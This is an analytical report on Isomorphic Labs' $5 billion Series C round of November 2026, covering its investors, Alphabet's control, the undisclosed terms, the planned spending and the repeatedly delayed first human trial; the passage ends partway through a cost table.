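# Isomorphic Labs' $5 billion Series C of November 2026

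## The $5 billion round and the company that raised it

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to design medicines. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set it up in 2021. Its founder and chief executive is Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. On 17 November 2026 the company announced a $5 billion Series C funding round (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Two investment firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led the round together. Private companies label successive sales of new shares by letter, so a Series C is normally the third large one.

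The company did not disclose its valuation, but Bloomberg had reported a figure of about $50 billion earlier in the month (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). The company had no drug in human trials. It reported "positive preclinical results", meaning results from laboratory or animal tests, in its own cancer and immunology work and in work with partners. It included no data with that statement and named no molecule.

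### From a target to an approved drug

Most drug projects begin with a target, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that plays some part in a disease and that a drug might block or activate. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to the target, then alter it repeatedly until it binds tightly enough, leaves similar proteins alone and lasts long enough in the body to be useful. The industry calls one such effort, from the first designs to a possible medicine, a programme. Many programmes aim for a small molecule, which chemists can synthesise and patients can often take as a pill. Others aim for a biologic, a much larger molecule such as an antibody, which usually has to be made by living cells. Drug companies call types of drug, such as small molecules and antibodies, modalities.

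Isomorphic's AI models, which it calls the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE) and has not released, are used at this early stage. The company acknowledges on its home page that predicting a molecule's shape has limits: "a structure prediction is not a medicine". A medicine also has to act on its target, spare similar molecules and safely change the course of a disease. Researchers can learn a good deal from computers and laboratory tests about whether a molecule acts on its target and what else it affects, but they have to test it in people to find out whether it safely changes the course of a disease.

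Before it can try, the company has to complete preclinical tests. Researchers test the chosen molecule on cells and animals to look for signs of harm and work out a first dose that people should tolerate. The company then asks a regulator for permission to start. In the United States it files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it may begin after 30 days if the agency does not object. Britain and the European Union have their own authorisations. According to Dina, Hassabis said in November that Isomorphic was on track with its regulatory submissions, which are presumably filings of this kind.

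Human trials come in three phases:

- Phase 1 tests mainly safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people. They are often healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs generally go straight to patients, so a Phase 1 cancer trial can give an early hint of whether tumours respond.
- Phase 2 looks for first signs of benefit, in up to a few hundred patients.
- Phase 3 tests for benefit in larger groups, from several hundred people to several thousand, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. It commonly takes between one and four years.

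If the results hold up, the company applies for approval, and the regulator's review takes about another year. No regulator has yet approved an AI-designed drug, meaning one whose molecule AI models found or largely shaped.

Isomorphic Labs (2022) cited studies that put the cost of bringing one drug to market at more than $2.5 billion and the time at close to a decade. It added that only about 12 per cent of drugs entering trials win FDA approval. A company that promises to improve on the industry's record has a reason to choose pessimistic figures, and published cost estimates vary a good deal, mostly because they account differently for failed drugs and for the years that investors wait for a return. The $2.5 billion is best read as an average that includes spending on failed drugs, since direct spending on a single successful drug is far lower.

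The 12 per cent figure matters more for judging Isomorphic. Hassabis says the company has more than 20 programmes. If 20 of them reached Phase 1 and then succeeded at the average rate, two or three would become approved drugs, though some will stop before Phase 1. The company argues that its molecules will beat the average, but it has no trial results to support this.

Better design also leaves much of the drug development timeline unchanged. Sifted's *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $600m from Thrive Capital* (2025) described the company's aim as halving the time it takes to find new medicines, but finding the molecule is only the first stage. A Phase 3 trial that has to follow patients for two years still takes two years, however quickly a model proposed the drug. AI could save time beyond the discovery stage only if it also reduced the number of failures, or if better-chosen drugs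 needed smaller trials.

Isomorphic has already pushed back its target for starting drug trials. Sifted reported that in March 2025 the company hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. In November he declined to give Bloomberg an updated target and said the company would have more to announce in 2027. Delays of a year or two are common in drug development and can have routine causes, such as a manufacturing problem or an additional animal study. Still, when the company announced the round, the first target date had passed and the second was six weeks away.

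### The company's history

Isomorphic grew out of DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could bind to it. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, showed that its AI system AlphaFold 2 could predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids alone, often to within about the width of an atom. Kahn (2021) reported in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery* that by late 2021 DeepMind had published predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins, including all those in the human body, and let anyone use them.

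Hassabis announced Isomorphic Labs in early November 2021. In the company's founding post (Isomorphic Labs, 2021), he described biology as "an information processing system, albeit an extraordinarily complex and dynamic one". If that is right, biology and information science may share an underlying structure. Mathematicians call two things with the same structure isomorphic, which is where the company got its name.

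Isomorphic entered a field in which, by Kahn's count, dozens of start-ups were already using AI to look for drugs, many of them with drugs in early human trials in 2021. In Kahn's account, DeepMind's machine-learning talent and Alphabet's nearly unlimited computing power set Isomorphic apart. Kahn also foresaw that academic researchers might worry about losing access to later advances once a commercial company had an interest in them. The worry was reasonable, because IsoDDE is not available to outsiders, whereas AlphaFold 2 is free to download.

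In May 2022 the company named its first management team, which combined expertise in drug discovery and machine learning. Miles Congreve, the chief scientific officer, was a chemist and co-inventor of the breast cancer drug ribociclib. Max Jaderberg came from DeepMind to run machine learning. He later became chief AI officer and then, on 1 January 2026, president, a change Isomorphic Labs (2025) had announced the previous November. He replaced Colin Murdoch, who moved to an advisory role.

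In May 2024 Isomorphic and Google DeepMind (DeepMind's name since a merger with another Google research group in 2023) released AlphaFold 3. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and small molecules, which is much closer to what a drug designer wants to know than the protein shapes the earlier model predicted. That October, Hassabis and the DeepMind researcher John Jumper shared half of the Nobel prize in chemistry for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold. The prize is good evidence for the science the company started from, but little evidence for investors that Isomorphic's molecules will work as drugs.

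Hassabis said in 2021 that he would be Isomorphic's chief executive for the "initial phase" while keeping the same job at DeepMind. He held both jobs until 2026, when he gave up the DeepMind one. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 5 August that he would become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over daily operations. Hassabis told staff that he would spend more time at Isomorphic.

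It is hard to say how much more. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the new role would let Hassabis put his "full attention" on the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Pichai also wrote that Hassabis would continue to lead Isomorphic. By then Jumper had left Google for Anthropic, a rival AI company.

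Isomorphic has kept its head office in London. It announced a second site, in Lausanne, Switzerland, in May 2023. A third followed in June 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the company placed its new chief medical officer, Ben Wolf (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). The appointment fits its plan to run its own trials, since a company that only designs molecules for others has little need for a chief medical officer.

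### Three funding rounds

Alphabet funded Isomorphic for more than three years after its founding. The company then began selling shares to other investors in venture rounds. A private company has no stock-market price, so it has to negotiate one with investors. Usually a single lead investor settles the price and terms and provides a large part of the money, and the others invest on much the same terms. The company issues new shares and receives the cash itself. Existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller fraction of the company.

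The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is that value plus the cash. The new investors' share is the cash divided by the post-money valuation. If investors put $20 million into a company at a pre-money valuation of $80 million, the post-money valuation is $100 million and they own 20 per cent. A founder who owned half of the company before the round would then own 40 per cent.

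Because no valuation has been published, nobody outside the deal can work out how much of Isomorphic the $5 billion bought. Even a published valuation would need careful interpretation, because it applies the price of the newest shares to all the others. New shares often come with rights that older ones lack, such as first claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company for less than investors hoped.

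Isomorphic's own releases give the dates, leads and amounts of its three rounds.

| Announced | Company's name for the round | Lead | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | "First external funding round" | Thrive Capital | $600 million |
| 12 May 2026 | Series B | Thrive Capital | $2.1 billion |
| 17 November 2026 | Series C | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | $5 billion |
| Total | | | $7.7 billion |

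Isomorphic Labs (2025) did not call the first round a Series A, but it was one in effect, because the company called the second a Series B. The second round came more than thirteen months after the first, and the third only six months after the second. The third raised nearly two thirds of the $7.7 billion total. Some of that money came from Alphabet or its investment arms, which took part in every round. The total excludes whatever Alphabet spent on the company before March 2025. In 2022 Isomorphic cited a cost of more than $2.5 billion for each approved drug, and at that rate $7.7 billion would pay for about three.

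The rounds grew much faster than the company's publicly visible progress towards patients. In March 2025 Hassabis said the money would help move Isomorphic's own programmes into clinical development. In May 2026 he called the approach "fundamentally sound" and said the task now was to scale it up (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). In November, when the company raised more than eight times as much as in the first round, he was still talking of driving the first programmes towards trials. Between March 2025 and November 2026 the company did publish test results for part of its engine, sign Johnson & Johnson as a partner alongside Eli Lilly and Novartis, and begin to report preclinical success. The investors may also have seen unpublished laboratory data.

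## Who invested and what is known of the terms

Isomorphic Labs named ten participants in the Series C and said that "several other new investors" had joined them. Four are American investment firms, three are state-backed, and the other three are Alphabet and two funds it finances. Isomorphic did not disclose how much any of them invested. The dates below come from the company's releases and, for the March 2025 round, from Tech.eu's *UK-based AI-first drug design and development company* (2026).

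| Investor | What it is | First known investment in Isomorphic |
|---|---|---|
| Greenoaks | San Francisco firm that takes large stakes in a small number of companies, mostly in technology | November 2026 |
| Sequoia Capital | Californian venture capital firm, an early investor in Google | November 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Californian venture capital firm with a biotech and healthcare team | November 2026 |
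| Thrive Capital | New York venture capital firm | March 2025 |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investor | May 2026 |
| Temasek | Singapore's state-owned investment company | May 2026 |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | British government fund for AI companies | May 2026 |
| Alphabet | Google's parent company | 2021, as founder |
| GV | Alphabet's venture capital fund, formerly Google Ventures | March 2025 |
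| CapitalG | Alphabet's fund for more mature companies, formerly Google Capital | May 2026 |

### The new investors

Greenoaks and Sequoia are the most important investors for judging whether the price is credible. An outside lead risks its clients' money and wants to pay as little as the company will accept, whereas a parent company funding its own subsidiary can choose almost any price because it is largely paying itself.

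Thrive brought that kind of outside pressure in March 2025. When it led again in May 2026, its interests were mixed because it already held shares. A higher price made the new shares more expensive but raised the value of the old ones. Greenoaks and Sequoia had no earlier stake, as far as Isomorphic's announcements show, so the November price is a better test than the May price. It is still the price that the keenest buyers accepted, since investors who thought it too high could stay out.

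Both lead investors gave their reasons for investing in the company's release. Neil Mehta, the founder of Greenoaks, said Isomorphic was building systems that can "predict complex biological behaviors with remarkable accuracy" and map a path to new medicines. Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, called Isomorphic's work "foundational technology for the future of medicine" and praised its "growing portfolio of drug candidates".

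Mehta's and Buhler's firms had just bought shares when the two men made these statements, and both gain if recruits, drug companies and later investors think well of Isomorphic. Neither cited a test result or explained why the price was right. Outsiders can partly check Mehta's claim about accuracy, because Isomorphic has published results for some of its models, but they cannot check Buhler's claim about the portfolio, because the company has not named any drug candidates.

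The money is better evidence than the statements, but it does not show that the investors think the drugs will probably work. Venture investors expect a few large successes to pay for many losses. Suppose a firm thinks its shares have a one-in-five chance of being worth ten times what it paid, and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average it would double its money, so the investment makes sense even though the firm thinks the company will probably fail.

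After Isomorphic's May round, an analyst at the data company PitchBook told BioSpace (*AI-fueled Isomorphic bags $2.1B, the second largest biotech round ever*) that such deals "give tech capital a place to go in biotech". Biotech investors had become more cautious and moved towards later-stage drugs. The analyst thought Alphabet's backing and a "DeepMind halo" had exempted Isomorphic from this trend.

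The list of investors in November fits that description. None of the four American firms is a biotech specialist, although Andreessen Horowitz has staff who work on biotech. The release included no statement from Andreessen Horowitz. A specialist fund would be better able than most technology investors to judge unpublished laboratory data. One may be among the unnamed investors, but Isomorphic would have had some reason to name it, since its presence would have answered an obvious doubt.

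The company also described the round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered to buy more shares than it wanted to sell at the agreed price. Outsiders cannot check this because private companies do not publish the offers they receive. Many such offers are also non-binding, and the company sets the target for the round itself. Dina attributed the claim to Isomorphic and did not say how large the excess was.

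Isomorphic apparently enlarged the round little, if at all, to take in excess demand from investors. EconoTimes' *Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion to Advance AI Drug Programs* (2026) links to the outlet's 6 November report, which already put the sum under discussion at $5 billion. The company may have turned investors away to avoid giving up more of its shares, or the excess may have been small.

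### Thrive and the Alphabet funds

All the existing investors bought shares again in November. Returning investors have usually seen more of a company's work than new ones, so their decision to continue is some evidence in the company's favor. But they also have a reason to keep a company they partly own well funded, and refusing to take part could alarm other investors.

Most of the investors' published reasons date from the May round. In the release for that round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) quoted Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, who said his firm's conviction had "only deepened" over the past year as the team built its drug design engine. Krishna Yeshwant, a managing partner at GV, said more specifically that he expected Isomorphic's approach to produce medicines "that will be better understood earlier in the process". If researchers know more about molecules before trials begin, fewer should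 fail. That is a sensible reason to invest, though only the trials can show whether fewer molecules do fail.

Yeshwant's firm, GV, is not independent of Isomorphic's parent, Alphabet. GV and CapitalG have their own staff and choose investments for financial return, but they invest Alphabet's money. The May release accurately listed CapitalG among the "new investors", but the fund was not a new source of money.

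Alphabet's explanation was more restrained than the others. Ruth Porat, its president and chief investment officer, spoke in May of the technology's "early promise" and called its progress "encouraging". She said the money would help bring treatments to market faster.

That does not explain why Alphabet wanted outside investors, because it could easily have paid for everything itself. At the end of June 2026 it held $242 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the second-quarter report to US regulators. The $5 billion round was about 2 per cent of that.

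Alphabet has not said why it brought in outside investors, but some reasons are easy to guess. Outside investors share the losses if the drugs fail. They also establish a market price for the shares, which helps if Isomorphic pays staff partly in shares or if Alphabet later wants to take the company public.

### The state-backed investors

MGX and Temasek joined as investors in May. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) described that month's round as having new support from sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state. Isomorphic's releases included no statement from either investor, but their general aims partly explain their interest. Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 to invest in AI, and Temasek counts longer lifespans among the long-term trends that guide its investments.

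Both can also wait longer than a typical venture fund, which has to return its clients' money after about ten years. A new drug can take most of that time to reach patients, and state investors generally have no such deadline.

The British fund did publish its reasons for investing. Sovereign AI (2026) said it exists to back founders at the frontier of AI whose companies are "built and anchored in the UK". Besides money, it offered Isomorphic access to the country's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas. Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, said the company's team deserved a country willing to match its ambition. Liz Kendall, the science and technology secretary, said the government wanted to ensure that Isomorphic's breakthroughs "are developed here".

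The government therefore wants research, skilled jobs and perhaps later factories in Britain as well as a financial return, and it could accept a poorer return to get them. Its participation is thus weaker evidence than a private investor's that the shares were worth the price.

How much influence the fund gained from its investment is unclear. It did not disclose the amount, but its stake is probably small, since the government announced the fund in 2025 with up to £500 million for all its investments. Neither the fund's announcement nor Isomorphic's included a promise to keep jobs or research in Britain. The company has its head office and much of its staff in London, but an American parent set it up and, on the available evidence, still controls it.

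### Alphabet's ownership and control

Alphabet owned all of Isomorphic before the first outside round. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a commercial copy of British company records from December 2025, shows one shareholder and lists Alphabet as the only "person with significant control". British law generally uses that term for anyone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or who can appoint most of the board. The shareholder count probably comes from a February 2025 statement, a month before Thrive invested, so it does not show who held shares at the end of that year.

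According to the same records, Isomorphic issued new shares in September 2024, while Alphabet was its sole owner, and its net assets rose by about £110 million that year, to £123 million. If the company was running at a loss, as research companies without products usually do, Alphabet must have put in more than £110 million in 2024.

Control of Isomorphic did not visibly change after the first outside round. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet still discussed the company among its Other Bets, the businesses outside Google's main operations. The Companies House register page *ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED* listed two directors in November 2025, both in post since the company's creation. One is a lawyer who gave Alphabet's California headquarters as his address, and the other is a business executive based in Dublin. Neither Hassabis nor anyone from Thrive was on the board.

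A different commercial copy, CorpSignals' *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, listed the same number of directors in the spring of 2026 but no owner with 25 per cent or more. If that were right, Alphabet would have given up more than three quarters of the company, almost all in a $600 million round. It is more likely that the site's software filled a gap in its data with a standard sentence, or that Alphabet now holds its shares through another company.

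Alphabet probably still holds a majority of Isomorphic after the two rounds of 2026. At the reported valuation of about $50 billion, the whole $5 billion would buy roughly a tenth of the company, and Alphabet bought some of those shares itself. Its stake could have fallen below half only if outside investors and staff already owned at least 44 per cent before November, or more if Alphabet bought much of the round. That is possible but unlikely, given how little outsiders seem to have paid in the earlier rounds.

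Alphabet's accounts show roughly how much outside investors put in. When a company that Alphabet controls sells shares to outsiders, Alphabet records the cash as proceeds from the "sale of interest in consolidated entities". Money from Alphabet, GV or CapitalG should not appear there, because the accounts cancel out payments within the group.

Alphabet recorded $400 million under this heading in the first quarter of 2025, when Isomorphic raised $600 million, and $558 million in the second quarter of 2026, when it raised $2.1 billion. If both recorded amounts went entirely to Isomorphic, outsiders supplied two thirds of the first round and a little over a quarter of the second, and Alphabet and its funds supplied the rest, about $200 million in the first and $1.5 billion in the second.

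These estimates have a wide margin of error. Alphabet does not break the figures down by company, and other subsidiaries sell shares too. It recorded another $3.2 billion from such sales in the first quarter of 2026, when Isomorphic announced no round. Some of the May investors may also have paid after the end of June, which would make the outside share larger than estimated.

Even so, the figures suggest that a parent company can supply most of the money in a round led by an outside investor. If Thrive and the other outside investors supplied only a quarter of the cash in May, Thrive could still have negotiated the price, but they would have had less to lose by agreeing to a high one. The same may be true of the November round, for which Isomorphic mentioned "continued significant investment from Alphabet" without giving an amount.

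### What the company has not disclosed

EconoTimes noted that Isomorphic had withheld its valuation, each investor's contribution and the terms of ownership. It had kept the valuation of its first outside round private as well, according to GZERO Media's *Meet Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff that aims to cure you* (2025). This is normal for a private company, but it leaves out several things that a reader would need to judge the deal:

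- **Each investor's amount.** Greenoaks and Sequoia may have supplied most of the $5 billion or a small part of it. The company has not said whether all the money has arrived either. Investors sometimes pay in instalments, with later ones depending on progress.
- **Alphabet's remaining share.** A majority would normally let Alphabet choose the directors and decide whether to sell the company. Much also depends on whether all shares carry equal votes.
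- **Board seats.** Lead investors often ask for one. Alphabet may have been reluctant, because some of Isomorphic's backers, including Thrive and MGX, also own shares in OpenAI, one of Google's main rivals.
- **Share rights.** The new shares may carry first claim on the proceeds of a sale, which can matter a great deal. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 5 per cent of a company that later sells for $5 billion. An ordinary 5 per cent stake would bring in $250 million, but an investor with this right could recover the full $1 billion.

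Some of the terms may become public through routine filings. A British company must report new shares to the registrar within a month of issuing them. The form, Companies House's *Return of allotment of shares* (2026), records the class of share, the number issued and the amount paid for each. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares gives an approximate valuation. Isomorphic filed such a return on 1 April 2025, the day after it announced its first outside round.

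The method works only if investors bought shares in the British company itself. If they bought shares in a holding company registered elsewhere, the British filing would show only cash transfers within the group.

Isomorphic's next annual statement to the registrar, due by early March 2027, should be the first to show any shareholder changes from both 2026 rounds. Alphabet will probably publish its 2026 annual report in February, and the report should include its proceeds from selling interests in subsidiaries in the final quarter. If that figure is well below $5 billion, Alphabet probably supplied much of the Series C itself.

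## What the company plans to do with the money

In its November release, Isomorphic Labs said it would use the $5 billion to develop IsoDDE and extend it to new areas of biology, work with partners to understand how diseases arise, build infrastructure for what it calls AI-led bioengineering, and set up the staff and systems to run clinical trials. The company has not published a budget, and the release gave no amount or deadline for any of these plans.

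Isomorphic Labs has named more uses for this money than it did for the $2.1 billion round in May, which it said would go on the engine, the pipeline and hiring, including clinical staff. Disease biology and infrastructure are new to the list. The company could spend almost any sum on either, but it can spend only a limited amount on trials in the next few years because it has no drug in human trials.

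### The design engine and new types of drug

Developing IsoDDE means paying for researchers, computing and data. A model that predicts how tightly a molecule binds to a protein learns from past measurements, but many proteins have few measurements. The company can make new ones, license data or share the cost with others. In written evidence to a 2026 British parliamentary inquiry into personalised medicine, Isomorphic Labs said its data sources included commercially licensed datasets, groups of patients, the health research database UK Biobank, and OpenBind, a consortium that measures how small molecules bind to proteins.

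The company expects all this to make discovery faster. Its president, Max Jaderberg, wrote in a September essay that IsoDDE can search for new molecules on a computer in days (reported in Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). An enthusiastic Chinese account of the essay, 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026), compared this with conventional screening, in which machines spend months or years testing a fixed library of 100,000 to a billion compounds. Even a billion is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^60 small molecules that chemists estimate could in principle be drugs.

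No computer can check 10^60 molecules one by one, so IsoDDE has to propose some, score them and try to improve on the best. The accuracy of those scores limits how well the search can work.

Isomorphic's estimates of how much time AI could save have grown. In 2024 Hassabis hoped to cut the discovery stage from an average of five years to two, according to Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024). In its 2026 evidence to the inquiry, the company said that finding a target and a candidate drug takes the industry six years on average, and that AI could cut this to months.

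Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Isomorphic's partner Novartis, similarly suggested that AI could eventually take five years off discovery, but that no algorithm could bypass safety trials in people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*). These are all forecasts, and Isomorphic turned five in 2026 without a drug in trials, although it presumably spent much of that time building the models.

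Hassabis also wants to use the money to move beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", including biologics, Dina reported. This would open up more targets, because biologics such as antibodies can often bind to broad, flat areas of proteins that are hard for small molecules to bind. Antibodies are too large to enter most cells easily, so they mainly act on proteins on the cell surface or in the blood, whereas small molecules can reach targets inside the cell.

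The move also brings new costs. A chemist can often make a small molecule within weeks, but a company developing an antibody has to engineer cells to produce it, then show that every batch is the same. The models also need different training data. Isomorphic Labs (2025) already described its engine as working across modalities when it first raised outside money, so Hassabis's plan probably has more to do with starting more programmes that use the software than with giving it a new ability.

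### Understanding disease

A well-designed molecule will still fail if its target has little to do with the disease. This is a common reason for failure in Phase 2, and better predictions of binding don't prevent it. To beat the industry's 12 per cent success rate by a wide margin, Isomorphic therefore has to choose better targets as well as design better molecules.

If people born with a less active version of a protein rarely develop a disease, a drug that blocks the protein is more likely to work. Isomorphic told the inquiry that drugs with support from human genetics are more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed in trials, citing *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), by Minikel, Painter, Dong and colleagues.

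The company said in November that it was creating a "partner ecosystem" for this work, but named no partners. The month before, it had joined the Virtual Biology Initiative, a project to produce data for AI models of living cells. Biohub, a nonprofit research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, runs the project. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced that Isomorphic, Google DeepMind and Meta would together invest $300 million. Jaderberg called Isomorphic a founding member and said no single organisation could produce the data needed.

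Biohub did not say how the three companies would divide the $300 million. An equal share would be $100 million, or 2 per cent of the Series C, and the full amount would be 6 per cent. Isomorphic made its commitment almost six weeks before it announced the round and has not said which funds it will use.

Researchers in the project will measure how cells respond to changes, such as the arrival of a drug or the loss of a gene, in far more cell types and conditions than anyone has studied. Biohub is also putting $400 million into new measuring tools, including microscopes that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue. The researchers hope to train a "virtual cell", a model that predicts a cell's response without an experiment. Isomorphic could use a good virtual cell to estimate, before making any molecules, whether acting on a target would change the course of a disease or harm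 healthy tissue. Nobody has yet built one good enough to replace experiments.

Biohub put the total commitment at $1.8 billion. That includes datasets on which the US National Institutes of Health had already spent more than $500 million, so the new commitments come to roughly $1.3 billion.

*Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the commercial funders will have exclusive access to the data for a year before it becomes public. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, said companies needed "some incentive" to take part. Isomorphic gains no lead over Google DeepMind or Meta from this arrangement, but it does gain one over most other companies that design drugs. A year is short compared with the time it takes to develop a drug, but it is long enough to train a model and choose targets before those competitors see the data.

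### Computing and laboratories

Isomorphic did not explain what it meant by the "global infrastructure" for AI-led bioengineering. Computing is surely part of it, since training a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and running it on millions of possible molecules takes still more. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company's supply of computing was secure. If Isomorphic rents from Google, part of the $5 billion will return to Alphabet as revenue, but the company has not said how much it pays for computing or to whom.

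The word "bioengineering" suggests that the company also plans to spend money on laboratories. Once software can propose molecules in days, making and testing them becomes the slow step, and automated equipment could speed it up. In January, Jaderberg told Fortune that "real wet-lab work", meaning experiments with chemicals and cells, was humbling.

### The pipeline

Isomorphic has more than 20 programmes, some of them its own, in cancer and immunology, and others with drug companies. It has not said how many there are of each kind, which proteins they target or how far along they are.

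The last omission makes the total hard to interpret. A programme begins when the company chooses a target, but formal safety studies usually start only after chemists have nominated a clinical candidate, the molecule the company intends to test in people. The count of "more than 20" could therefore include programmes that began as recently as last month.

The company's recruitment suggests it has work at both ends of this process. In the job advertisement *Research Leader / Senior Research Investigator (Computational Drug Design), London*, open in November, it sought one kind of specialist to select targets and find the first molecules that bind to them, and another to guide active programmes towards a nominated candidate. Isomorphic Labs says on its home page that its lead internal programmes are "now advancing towards the clinic".

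Jaderberg went further in the May release, saying that the engine "works" and had identified "viable candidates with unprecedented speed" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). But when the company reported positive preclinical results in November, it did not say which candidate it would test first or when, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) pointed out.

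A company at this stage has an ordinary reason to keep its target secret, since a competitor that learns it can start its own programme. But "positive preclinical results" could mean that a molecule blocked its target in a dish of cells, shrank tumours in mice, or passed a full set of animal safety studies. Passing the safety studies would be the best sign that a trial is close, though many cancer drugs that work in mice go on to fail in people.

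In early November Jaderberg went further, saying "Our hypothesis has been proven." The same week, he told a conference in London that the company's drug work was still preclinical and in its "first innings", meaning at an early stage.

Whether the claim is fair depends on which hypothesis is meant. Isomorphic's private data may well support the hypothesis that AI can design molecules that perform well in the laboratory. The public evidence is mainly computer tests of IsoDDE that Isomorphic published in February. According to 新智元, Jaderberg's September essay added a chart comparing ways to improve a molecule aimed at an anonymous "Target D". Without the target's name, outside chemists cannot repeat the work or compare the results with existing drugs.

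Isomorphic has not proven that AI-designed molecules make better medicines, and it could not have done so without trials. Investors need this to be true, because good laboratory results are worth little if the drugs fail as often as everyone else's.

### What a first trial requires

Regulators in different countries use different forms, but before a new drug's first trial they all want broadly the same information:

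- **Laboratory and animal results.** These show what the drug does, how the body absorbs and removes it, and what harm it causes at which dose. For a small molecule, companies normally run toxicity studies in two species, one of them a rodent.
- **Manufacturing details.** The company has to describe how it makes the drug, how pure and stable it is, and how it will keep the batches consistent.
- **The trial plan.** This covers who can take part, how quickly doses will rise, what the doctors will monitor and when they must stop. An ethics committee reviews the plan as well.

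The safety studies and manufacturing work commonly take a year or more after a company chooses its candidate. The official review is much quicker, with the FDA having 30 days to object. Isomorphic noted in its evidence that Britain introduced a 14-day assessment route for Phase 1 trials in April 2026.

Isomorphic would like regulators to give computer predictions more weight in these applications. It told the inquiry that Britain lacked clear guidance on how its regulator would treat predictions of a drug's toxicity or binding, and asked for a national commission to write that guidance. It also hopes to use laboratory test data to train models that could one day predict toxicity at the start of a project. For its first trials, however, the company will almost certainly have to submit conventional safety studies, so AI will save it little time at this stage.

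The clinical spending in the November plan goes beyond these applications. Running trials requires doctors to design them, statisticians, people to track side effects, and manufacturers to supply the drug, and companies often hire contractors for much of this. Isomorphic also mentioned "translational" work, which connects laboratory findings to patients. Researchers might develop a blood or tissue test that shows whether a drug is reaching its target, or which patients are most likely to respond. The company told the inquiry that trials of such targeted medicines would depend on genetic and tissue data that Britain's health service does not yet reliably collect and share.

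### The changing trial date

Isomorphic had first raised hopes of a clinical trial by the end of 2025. Some months later, in July 2025, its then president, Colin Murdoch, said the company was "getting very close" and was "staffing up now" (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*). The year ended without a trial. In May 2026, Hassabis told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" when he set the 2025 date and had meant preclinical trials, which the company had since begun (Quartz, 2026). He would not name the drug or the disease.

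| Date | Speaker | Position on the first human trial | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Isomorphic | Hoped for by the end of 2025 | Sifted |
| July 2025 | Murdoch | "Getting very close" | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Expected by the end of 2026 | Dina |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | The 2025 date referred to preclinical trials; aim still the end of 2026 | Quartz |
| Early November 2026 | Jaderberg | Work still preclinical | Dina |
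| 17 November 2026 | Hassabis | No new target; more to announce in 2027 | Dina |

Hassabis may have misspoken when he gave the 2025 date, but Murdoch, the company's president, thought human trials were near. He said the next big milestone was "starting to put these things into human beings", but 16 months later the trials had not begun.

The company now says its regulatory submissions are on track. Hassabis gave no date, so outsiders cannot tell what they are on track for, or whether the company has filed a full application or is still preparing one. A first trial in 2027 seems likely if the safety studies go well. In its evidence, Isomorphic gave the average time for commercial trials in Britain as 122 days, which apparently means the time to set one up. At that pace, an application filed on the day of the funding announcement would lead to a trial in about March 2027.

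### How long $5 billion could last

Isomorphic's past spending was small compared with the new round. According to Sifted, it lost £60 million after tax in 2023, up from £17 million in 2022. In 2023 it spent £49 million on research and development and had 71 staff. At $1.25 to the pound, that year's loss was about $75 million, so $5 billion would cover more than 65 years of losses at the same rate.

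The loss for 2024 was probably somewhat larger. Sifted reported that Isomorphic received £182 million from its parent that August, while its net assets rose by only about £110 million over the year. If it received no other capital, it lost roughly £72 million, or $90 million. The $5 billion would cover losses at that rate for about 55 years. The accounts for 2025, which were due by 30 September 2026, should show more clearly how fast spending grew after the first outside round.

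The company raised the money to spend much more, so neither calculation is a forecast. Adding the cost of trials makes the test more useful. Costs vary greatly with the disease and the number of patients, so the amounts below are round figures for illustration. They are based on all 20 programmes reaching Phase 1, which is generous, and half continuing to Phase 2.

| Spending over five years | Assumption | Total |
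|---|---|---|
| Safety studies and Phase 1 | 20 programmes at $30 million each | $0.6 billion |
| Phase 2 | 10 trials at $50 million each | $0.5 billion |
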